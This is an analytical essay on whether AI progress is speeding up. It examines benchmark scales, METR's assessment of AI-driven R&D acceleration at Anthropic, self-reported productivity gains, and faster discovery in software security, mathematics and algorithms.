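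METR has estimated the likely size of a related error. When estimates of task length are noisy, the longest ones are probably too high. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% cut removes about half a doubling, and a 60% cut removes about 1.3. Over two years, a doubling time of 109 days gives about three more doublings than one of 196 days, so this error could account for part of the speed-up, but probably less than half.

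### Units with a meaning outside the test

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is less critical of measures whose units matter in their own right, such as time horizons, the profits that AI agents earn, and studies of how much faster people work with AI. Lewis thinks money is the least bad. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

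METR's new "expenditure horizon" measures AI in dollars. It is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Dollars have equal steps and a true zero, so later results could show acceleration in this measure. But cheaper chips would also raise the figure, even if the models were no more capable.

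A natural unit also doesn't determine the shape of the curve. Take three successive models that make fewer and fewer errors.

| Model | Error rate | Improvement | Tasks per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | – | 10 |
| Second | 1% | 9 points | 100 |
| Third | 0.1% | 0.9 points | 1,000 |

Progress slows sharply if you count errors, but the number of tasks between errors grows tenfold with each model. Both units are natural. A company that pays for every mistake gains most from the first improvement, while someone who wants to leave an AI system unattended may care more about how many tasks it completes between errors. Because the right scale depends on the use, no single scale is right for capability in general.

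Different natural units can also give conflicting results. Kwa reports that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. In 2025, Marcus had already objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* to measuring how hard a problem is for AI by how long it takes people.

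Pretraining loss has a precise definition too, but its relation to ability is unknown. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible value. If that is right, the loss would fall more and more slowly even while ability grew steadily. This effect would tend to hide a real speed-up, so it can't explain why the loss fell faster in 2026.

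### A level or a date?

Comparing companies' curves can distinguish a faulty scale from a real speed-up, even when the correct scale is unknown. If the scale is faulty at a certain level of capability, each company's curve should bend when its models reach that level, whatever the date. An industry-wide speed-up should instead bend all the curves at the same time, even if the companies' models are at different levels.

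In the example below, Lab B starts a year behind Lab A. In the first case, both improve steadily but the scale exaggerates every gain above 30 by a factor of two. In the second, the scale is accurate and both labs double their pace in year 2.

| Year | Lab A, either case | Lab B, faulty scale | Lab B, real speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
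| 4 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 5 | 90 | 70 | 80 |

Lab A's scores are the same in both cases, so its record alone can't show which is true. Lab B's curve bends in year 3 if the scale is faulty and in year 2 if the speed-up is real. If the scale is faulty, B also reaches each of A's scores exactly one year after A, because relabelling the scores doesn't change when one lab matches another. If the speed-up is real, B reaches 50 only half a year after A.

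The public record allows a rough version of this test. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI climbed from 127 with GPT-4o to 142.5 with o1 in about seven months of 2024. Anthropic took almost a year and a half to cover a similar range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in mid-2024, and the gains reported since then put Opus 4.5 at roughly 145 in November 2025. This difference suggests that the scale doesn't simply exaggerate gains in that range, since that should have made both companies seem to speed up there.

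Anthropic's line bent later, around October 2025 according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By then OpenAI had already reached 150 with GPT-5, and the industry's record on Epoch's index rose at about the same pace before and after that point. The two companies' lines bent at different dates and levels, which suggests that each company changed something of its own, since a single fault in the scale would not produce this pattern.

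The test is limited because Anthropic's figures come from its own index, which could have a fault that Epoch's doesn't. It also can't rule out the other half of Lewis's explanation, that newer benchmarks favour reasoning. OpenAI trained reasoning models first, so a shift towards reasoning in the benchmarks would have helped it first. Someone could check this by scoring both companies' models on a fixed set of tests from before 2024, though the best models may already score too close to the maximum on those tests.

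Pretraining loss may eventually allow a cleaner comparison. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private text with the same tokenizer, and the model's loss of 0.819 is close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. A series of such results from a second company could show acceleration, but a single result can't.

### Which claims survive?

Claims about order and dates don't depend on the scale. We can say which of two models does better on a test, when a model first solved a certain kind of problem, and how many months one company trails another. Claims about a specific quantity can also be valid if they are limited to that quantity. For example, "METR's time horizon has been doubling about every four months" can be true even if nobody knows how much improvement in capability a doubling represents.

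Whether AI capability as a whole follows an exponential or a hyperbola depends on the scale used to measure it. Even a hyperbola that fitted Epoch's index perfectly would therefore still be weak evidence of a singularity.

A large change of pace would be easier to establish than a small one. Lewis accepts that people can roughly rank some intervals without a proper scale. The gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, though democracy has no agreed unit. Similarly, a tenfold speed-up in AI would probably show on any reasonable scale. The speed-up on Epoch's index was about twofold, not much more than the 1.5-fold difference in steepness that Lewis found between older and newer benchmarks. I still think a real speed-up on maths and programming tests is the better explanation, mainly because the companies'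 trends don't all bend at the same level, but its size is very uncertain.

The argument about runaway progress depends less on the capability scale than the charts do. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the loop's strength by multiplying the points gained from each doubling of software efficiency by the growth in research input for each point. If the index exaggerated every gain twofold, a doubling of efficiency would bring twice as many points, but each point would add half as many doublings of research input, so the product would stay the same, provided both numbers came from the same part of the scale. Software efficiency and research input each have a true zero, so the condition for runaway progress can be stated without any unit of capability.

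## How much is AI speeding up the companies that build it?

Software efficiency and research input both have natural units, but only the AI companies have good records of them. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR study its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

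### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

Zvi Mowshowitz reprints METR's summary of the material it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute by domain, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these left out some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share.

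Before seeing the data, METR would have been surprised by a large acceleration. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing supplies of computing power, so a clear speed-up would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary. METR's team still disagreed after seeing the data, but most of those who worked on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

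### Twice as fast, by one index

METR's main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. It compares how fast Anthropic's scores have grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimates below treat the earlier pace as 1.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it |
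| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, one year produces nearly as much progress as two years did before. The 95% interval covers only statistical error within the main analysis. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give results from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the earlier pace, so METR's judgement of 1.3 to 3 times is a better guide to the uncertainty.

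Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first would mean that 1.9 is too high, but 1.9 could still be right under the second.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 report because METR had data on newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. These unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, though Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at public models could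 still argue this.

Comparing released and unreleased models can, however, exaggerate recent progress if analysts date them differently. Suppose a company improves at a steady pace and always releases a model three months after training ends. If analysts date the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the last twelve months will seem to contain fifteen months of progress, and the pace will appear to have risen by a quarter. Dating every model by the end of training would remove this error.

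The estimate depends just as much on the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 25% faster, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. AECI also focuses on tasks that a computer can check, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. The acceleration could also be higher than estimated, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

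### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now advancing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would still be advancing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the main reasons for it.

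The most obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic trained its models with more compute. But training compute was already growing during the baseline period, so it could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR saw the figures for training compute in many areas and says it is confident that compute growth didn't cause the acceleration. The public can't check those figures, but Kaplan's remark that most Claude models of 2026 used under 10²⁶ calculations is some evidence for METR's conclusion.

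Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't rule out all computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

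AI would have to multiply researchers' output by 5.3 to speed up software progress 2.5 times through labour alone. If computing for experiments grows in proportion to labour, multiplying each by 2.5 is enough. Tadepalli calculates that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic added computing because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that increase. But a speed-up that needs more chips as well as better models will be harder to repeat, because chips cost money and take time to install, while a company can give every researcher a better model almost at once.

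METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that as late as spring 2026 Anthropic attributed a sudden gain to human efforts, not AI, without sharing details. Todd also doubted at the time that AI-assisted research was the cause, and preferred other explanations, such as a larger model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large.

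AI can still be the main cause by October if its contribution grew over the year. But if the pace was a steady 1.9, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution rose. That is possible, since a larger model or an expansion of reinforcement learning gives a boost that wears off, but it would be a convenient coincidence. The pace may instead have still been rising during the year, which a single average rate would hide.

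Researchers told METR that the speed-up came mainly from people working with AI. METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though the researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. It isn't confident in this finding, and it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived.

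### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had done so and whether the report's conclusions depended on what was removed. The conclusions did depend on the removed material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

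Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable concern if the risk comes from the speed of the whole industry. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence which, as METR admits, had several plausible interpretations.

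Some details of the process bear on that trust:

- Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion on the matter.
- One member of the team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, and received and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.
- METR depends on companies for access, and notes that criticising redactions could cost it access in future.

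However, METR has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It faulted the report's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private version's main indicators.

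The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from computing or other inputs. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

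### Twelve times as productive?

A doubling of overall progress sounds small compared with the speedups Anthropic's employees report in their own work. The figures below come from different groups answering different questions, so they show only a rough trend.

| Model in use | Self-reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Median 2 times, mean over 3, among heavy users |
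| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | About 4 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| Most capable internal model (October 2026) | About 12 times |

Researchers doubted these numbers from the start. In a thread quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, Hjalmar Wijk of METR suspected that the Opus 4.5 figures were inflated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what Anthropic's survey question was and how long people spent answering it. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic only about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

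The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. According to Infobae, METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. An engineer might write a program in an afternoon instead of two weeks, then wait a week for chips to test it on. The answers also depend on what people compare themselves with. Someone who runs ten experiments that would never have been worth doing by hand may count all ten as extra output, even if only one was useful.

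People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and allowed AI tools on about half of them. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, yet afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

That trial is now a poor guide to the effect of AI tools, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) cites newer data in which developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought this estimate was probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so held back the tasks where it would have helped most.

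The developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's figure of 12 is inflated by the same factor, the true figure is 8. A bias of that size therefore can't explain all of Anthropic's figure, though the bias may have changed since then as the tools improved.

### Counting code and completed tasks

Records of output don't rely on self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how much code the company's engineers merge into its shared programs. The amount per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code itself, and rose more steeply in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

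Kwa (2026) argued that if lines of code increased eightfold and each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as planning experiments and reading results. In the Cobb-Douglas case, eight times as much code with no change in the other work multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code can fully replace the other work, output rises at least fourfold.

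If code couldn't replace any other work, the amount of code would at most double, as a reader points out in a discussion of Kwa's note. Coding used to take half the researcher's time, so even instant coding would only double the time left for other work, and nobody would need more code than that work could use. An eightfold increase in code rules this case out, unless much of the extra code is waste.

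The conclusion depends mainly on the quality of the code. If the average line is worth half what it used to be, an eightfold increase in code counts as a fourfold one, and the gain in the Cobb-Douglas example falls from 2.8 to 2. If it is worth a quarter as much, the gain is 1.4. A drop this large is plausible, because AI tends to write long programs and engineers may now keep tools they would once have used and thrown away. Kwa presents the argument as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

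*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, estimated how often the company's agents completed tasks from its researchers unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

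To see how this could affect speed, suppose a researcher gives every task of this length to an agent, then does any failed tasks by hand. Suppose also that instructing and checking the agent takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Work left for the researcher | 77% | 54% |
| Instructing and checking | 10% | 10% |
| Total time, compared with working alone | 87% | 64% |
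| Speed-up | 1.15 times | 1.56 times |

The agents' success rate doubled, but the researcher's speed rose by only about a third. Even if checking took no time, the speed-up in October would be less than 1.9 times, far below 12 times, because the researcher would still have to do the 54% of tasks the agents failed. The two figures are for different companies, though, and OpenAI's counts only unaided successes. An agent that needs a hint after doing most of a task counts as a failure, even though it may have saved hours.

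### From twice the progress to ten times the researcher

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes that the staff polls may be roughly right. Cotra's argument starts from the doubling of overall progress and asks how much faster researchers would have to work to cause it. It multiplies several uncertain estimates:

| Step | Result | Main assumption | Reason for doubt |
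|---|---|---|---|
| Overall progress speeds up | 2 times | AECI measures capability well enough | 1.4 times with all developers' models; Lewis's doubts about such scales |
| Software progress speeds up more | 2–3 times | Training compute kept growing at its old rate | The supporting figures are not public |
| Labour speeds up more still | 4–9 times | Labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour sped up | Tadepalli; Whitfill and Wu's second model |
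| Harder ideas raise the requirement | About 10 times | Returns diminish at a moderate rate | Published estimates vary widely |
| The speed-up compounds | Superintelligence within a year | Each gain causes a further gain at least as large | Naam; the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues |

The second row follows from the definition of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, which is three times as fast as before. If software used to contribute two units and compute one, software has to contribute five, which is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration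 and about how much of it is due to AI.

The third row uses the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, where research input is the square root of the product of labour and computing. If computing doesn't change, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour, so a modest change in the starting figure has a large effect. The next table is calculated on the assumption that software and computing contributed equally to the earlier pace and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

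| Overall pace | Software pace | Labour needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range for the acceleration runs from the effect of a useful assistant to a speed-up larger than the employees report. If labour is a poorer substitute for experiments than assumed here, a larger speed-up would be needed to explain the doubling, and in the extreme case labour alone couldn't have caused it.

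The fourth row is the hardest to estimate. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that software efficiency and research input had each been tripling every year. If progress is proportional to research input, those rates imply that each doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard.

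After six months at twice the old software pace, efficiency is 1.7 times as high as it would have been. Keeping up that pace then requires 2 × 1.7, or about 3.5, times the normal research input, which takes 12 times the normal labour. After six months at three times the old pace, efficiency is three times as high as it would have been, so research input has to be nine times normal and labour 81 times normal.

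Cotra's tenfold figure is thus near the low end of what these assumptions imply, though Cotra says the number could plausibly be much higher or lower. Nobody at Anthropic reports an 81-fold gain. If software progress did triple for six months, either ideas were not getting harder to find as quickly as assumed, or something besides labour had also increased. The extra computing for experiments that Tadepalli mentions would fit the second explanation.

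Cotra notes that a tenfold gain is surprisingly close to the employees' 12-fold estimate. This deserves some weight because the two figures come from different kinds of evidence. But the calculation could have produced almost any figure from 3 to 80, so agreement with one of its middle values isn't strong confirmation. METR makes the weaker claim that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

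Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, so that they think, read and type ten times as fast. Giving each researcher nine new colleagues would achieve much less. A large uplift could come from removing most of the slow work around decisions that people still make, without any autonomous AI scientist.

### Would the acceleration compound?

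The last step leads to Cotra's claim that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old pace between October 2025 and October 2026, so it was moving at about twice that pace. If the pace doubled after every such two years' worth, the next would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, and all the later doublings would fit into the following year. This is the hyperbola from the start of the report. The time needed for training would again rule out its later steps, but a few early ones might be enough to change the world.

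METR's main result, a factor of 1.9, doesn't show compounding because it compares one average rate with another. A single step up to a faster, steady pace would produce the same factor. To show compounding, Anthropic's scores would have to accelerate again. METR's remark that some growth rates had recently risen further hints at this, but the public can't see which rates rose or by how much.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if research input doubles for every 4.5 points on Epoch's index. Anthropic's employees say their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October. If they are right, and the whole gain counts as research input, the loop was self-sustaining only if the new model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. The gap was probably larger, since the highest public score on the index rose by 11 points between June and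 November.

If labour is half of research, as Cotra assumes, doubling productivity raises research input by a factor of only 1.4. The new model would then have to be less than about 2.3 points better. On these figures, the loop had become strong by autumn 2026 but probably fell short of sustaining itself, even if the staff polls were accurate. Anthropic hasn't published the internal scores that would settle the question.

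### How forecasters responded

Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years and said it implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Zvi Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had already expected something similar, and he was surprised that METR was surprised. One forecast he cites put the speed-up for 2026 at only 1.15 to 1.3 times. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automated research. If that trend held, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

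*AI 2027* is a common yardstick in these discussions. The scenario, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a fictional company whose AI makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By November, Mowshowitz judged that reality was several months ahead of the scenario.

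Both assessments can be right, because the first covers benchmarks and other quantities during 2025, and the second covers the effect of AI on research in late 2026. The scenario's threefold figure is for algorithms alone, so METR's doubling of overall progress has to be converted using Cotra's second step, which gives two to three times, before the two can be compared.

Patel changed his mind more because of the speed of progress in mathematics than because of any measurement of researchers' productivity. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being enough like mathematics, rather than on METR's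 redacted evidence.

Ege Erdil, who had helped to estimate how quickly returns diminish in software research, was not persuaded. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. If progress continued at twice its old pace for the fourteen years until then, it would equal 28 years of progress at the old pace. Erdil's date therefore implies either that full automation requires a great deal more progress or that the faster pace won't last.

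## Have science and the economy sped up as well?

The measurements so far concern AI models and the companies that build them. A singularity in the sense of accelerating change would involve technology as a whole, so discoveries in other fields should be arriving faster too. In August 2026 METR gathered what public records of discoveries it could find and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026, when it thought AI's effects might begin to show. People were finding software vulnerabilities far faster than before, and mathematicians were probably solving problems faster. Records for efficient algorithms, the closest of the three to AI research, showed no clear acceleration.

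### Security flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a program or its data. The table gives METR's counts for two widely used internet tools (cURL and OpenSSL), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The fourth column scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
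|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 11 times | At least 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The low shares for Firefox and Microsoft may understate AI's role, because people who report flaws don't always mention their tools. Microsoft told customers in July to expect more fixes as AI helped defenders find problems.

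Many of the new flaws are minor, but the serious ones have increased too. cURL had two flaws above the lowest severity rating in 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026. The security company VulnCheck, quoted by METR, counted 45% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have used. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its discovery, so that gap may narrow.

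The number of flaws found is also an odd measure of progress, because existing programs contain only so many. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws and its developers find 10% of those left each year. A new tool that finds half of those left each year would uncover 50 in its first year, 25 in its second and about 12 in its third. By then the yearly count would be almost back to its old level, even though the tool finds five times the share that the old methods did. The surge of 2026 is strong evidence that AI has made searching more productive, but we can't extrapolate from it.

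### Mathematics before and after August

METR was cautious about mathematics because the available counts were poor. Combinatorics submissions to arXiv, where mathematicians post new papers, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. The website for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős records when a problem's status changed, not when someone solved it. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of those problems changed to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old.

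Raw totals can be an even worse measure of progress. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website that invited volunteers' AI agents to work on open problems. Many of the solved problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and in some cases the agents correctly proved a wrongly worded version of the problem.

Lists drawn up in advance are more reliable. People solved 13 of the 100 open problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. They solved three more, one of them only in part, in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Even at the old pace, there would be about a one in eight chance of solving that many or more in eight months, so METR was right to call this kind of evidence weak.

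In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

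The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and a computer checked every step in a language called Lean. The organisations behind Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in the 26 years before METR wrote its survey, and AI then helped to solve two more in three months.

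djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, gives the best count so far. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and finds that AI and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. At a yearly rate of 64, the recent pace is 16 times the old record. The ranking could be biased if it includes papers written in response to the AI results, but that would hardly explain a factor of 16.

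Counterexamples make up a minority of the results, though some people had suspected that searching for them was AI's real strength. In djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's October release at 21%.

Like the hidden flaws, the famous problems will run out. Fewer than 70 of djbinder's top 100 remain, so the recent pace could last only about another year, even if the models keep improving. The count is evidence of a huge jump in the rate of solutions, but not that the rate will keep rising.

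It is less clear whether mathematics as a whole has sped up as much. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal warned in an open letter that solving famous problems by machine could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, describes a possible future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and yet progress stalls, though he doesn't predict it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he argues in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics eventually helps the rest of science. If he is right, an effect on technology would come later, once people or AI systems had absorbed the new ideas.

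### Why haven't algorithms improved faster?

METR followed seven records of algorithmic progress and found no clear acceleration in any of them. Stockfish, a free chess program, gained about 675 rating points through better software between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, and that rate has not risen recently. Its developers credited a language model with a single change, which made the program 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as scheduling, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its annual releases from 2022 to 2025.

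AI contributed to two contests in which people try to train a small model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. In one, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, an improvement that was not unusually large for the contest. In the other, the nanoGPT speedrun, five contributions from AI accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement.

METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple model beat the existing record on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. It suggested four reasons why AI might have sped up some fields more than others:

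- People may have spent far more on AI in some fields. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
- Some kinds of discovery may be easier for language models, compared with people, than others.
- Companies may keep some discoveries secret.
- Some records may be too poor to show an acceleration that is really happening.

Secrecy is a plausible explanation for the results on algorithms that train AI models, especially since METR later found a large speed-up at Anthropic in data it couldn't publish. Secrecy explains little about the results for Stockfish, which is developed in the open, or Gurobi, whose makers want customers to know how fast it is. Poor data can't explain the Stockfish results either, because testers play each version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. Spending may well account for much of the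 surge in vulnerabilities, but the October proofs cost little to produce.

That leaves differences in difficulty, which matrix multiplication helps to illustrate. In August its exponent was the flattest of METR's records, having fallen only from 2.3737 to 2.3713 in six improvements since 2010. OpenAI's October result of 2.25 lowered it by about 50 times as much as those six combined. In November OpenAI claimed in a preprint that no exact algorithm can do better, as Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims instead that the best possible exponent is 2. If OpenAI is right, the record will stay flat from now on because no further improvement is possible.

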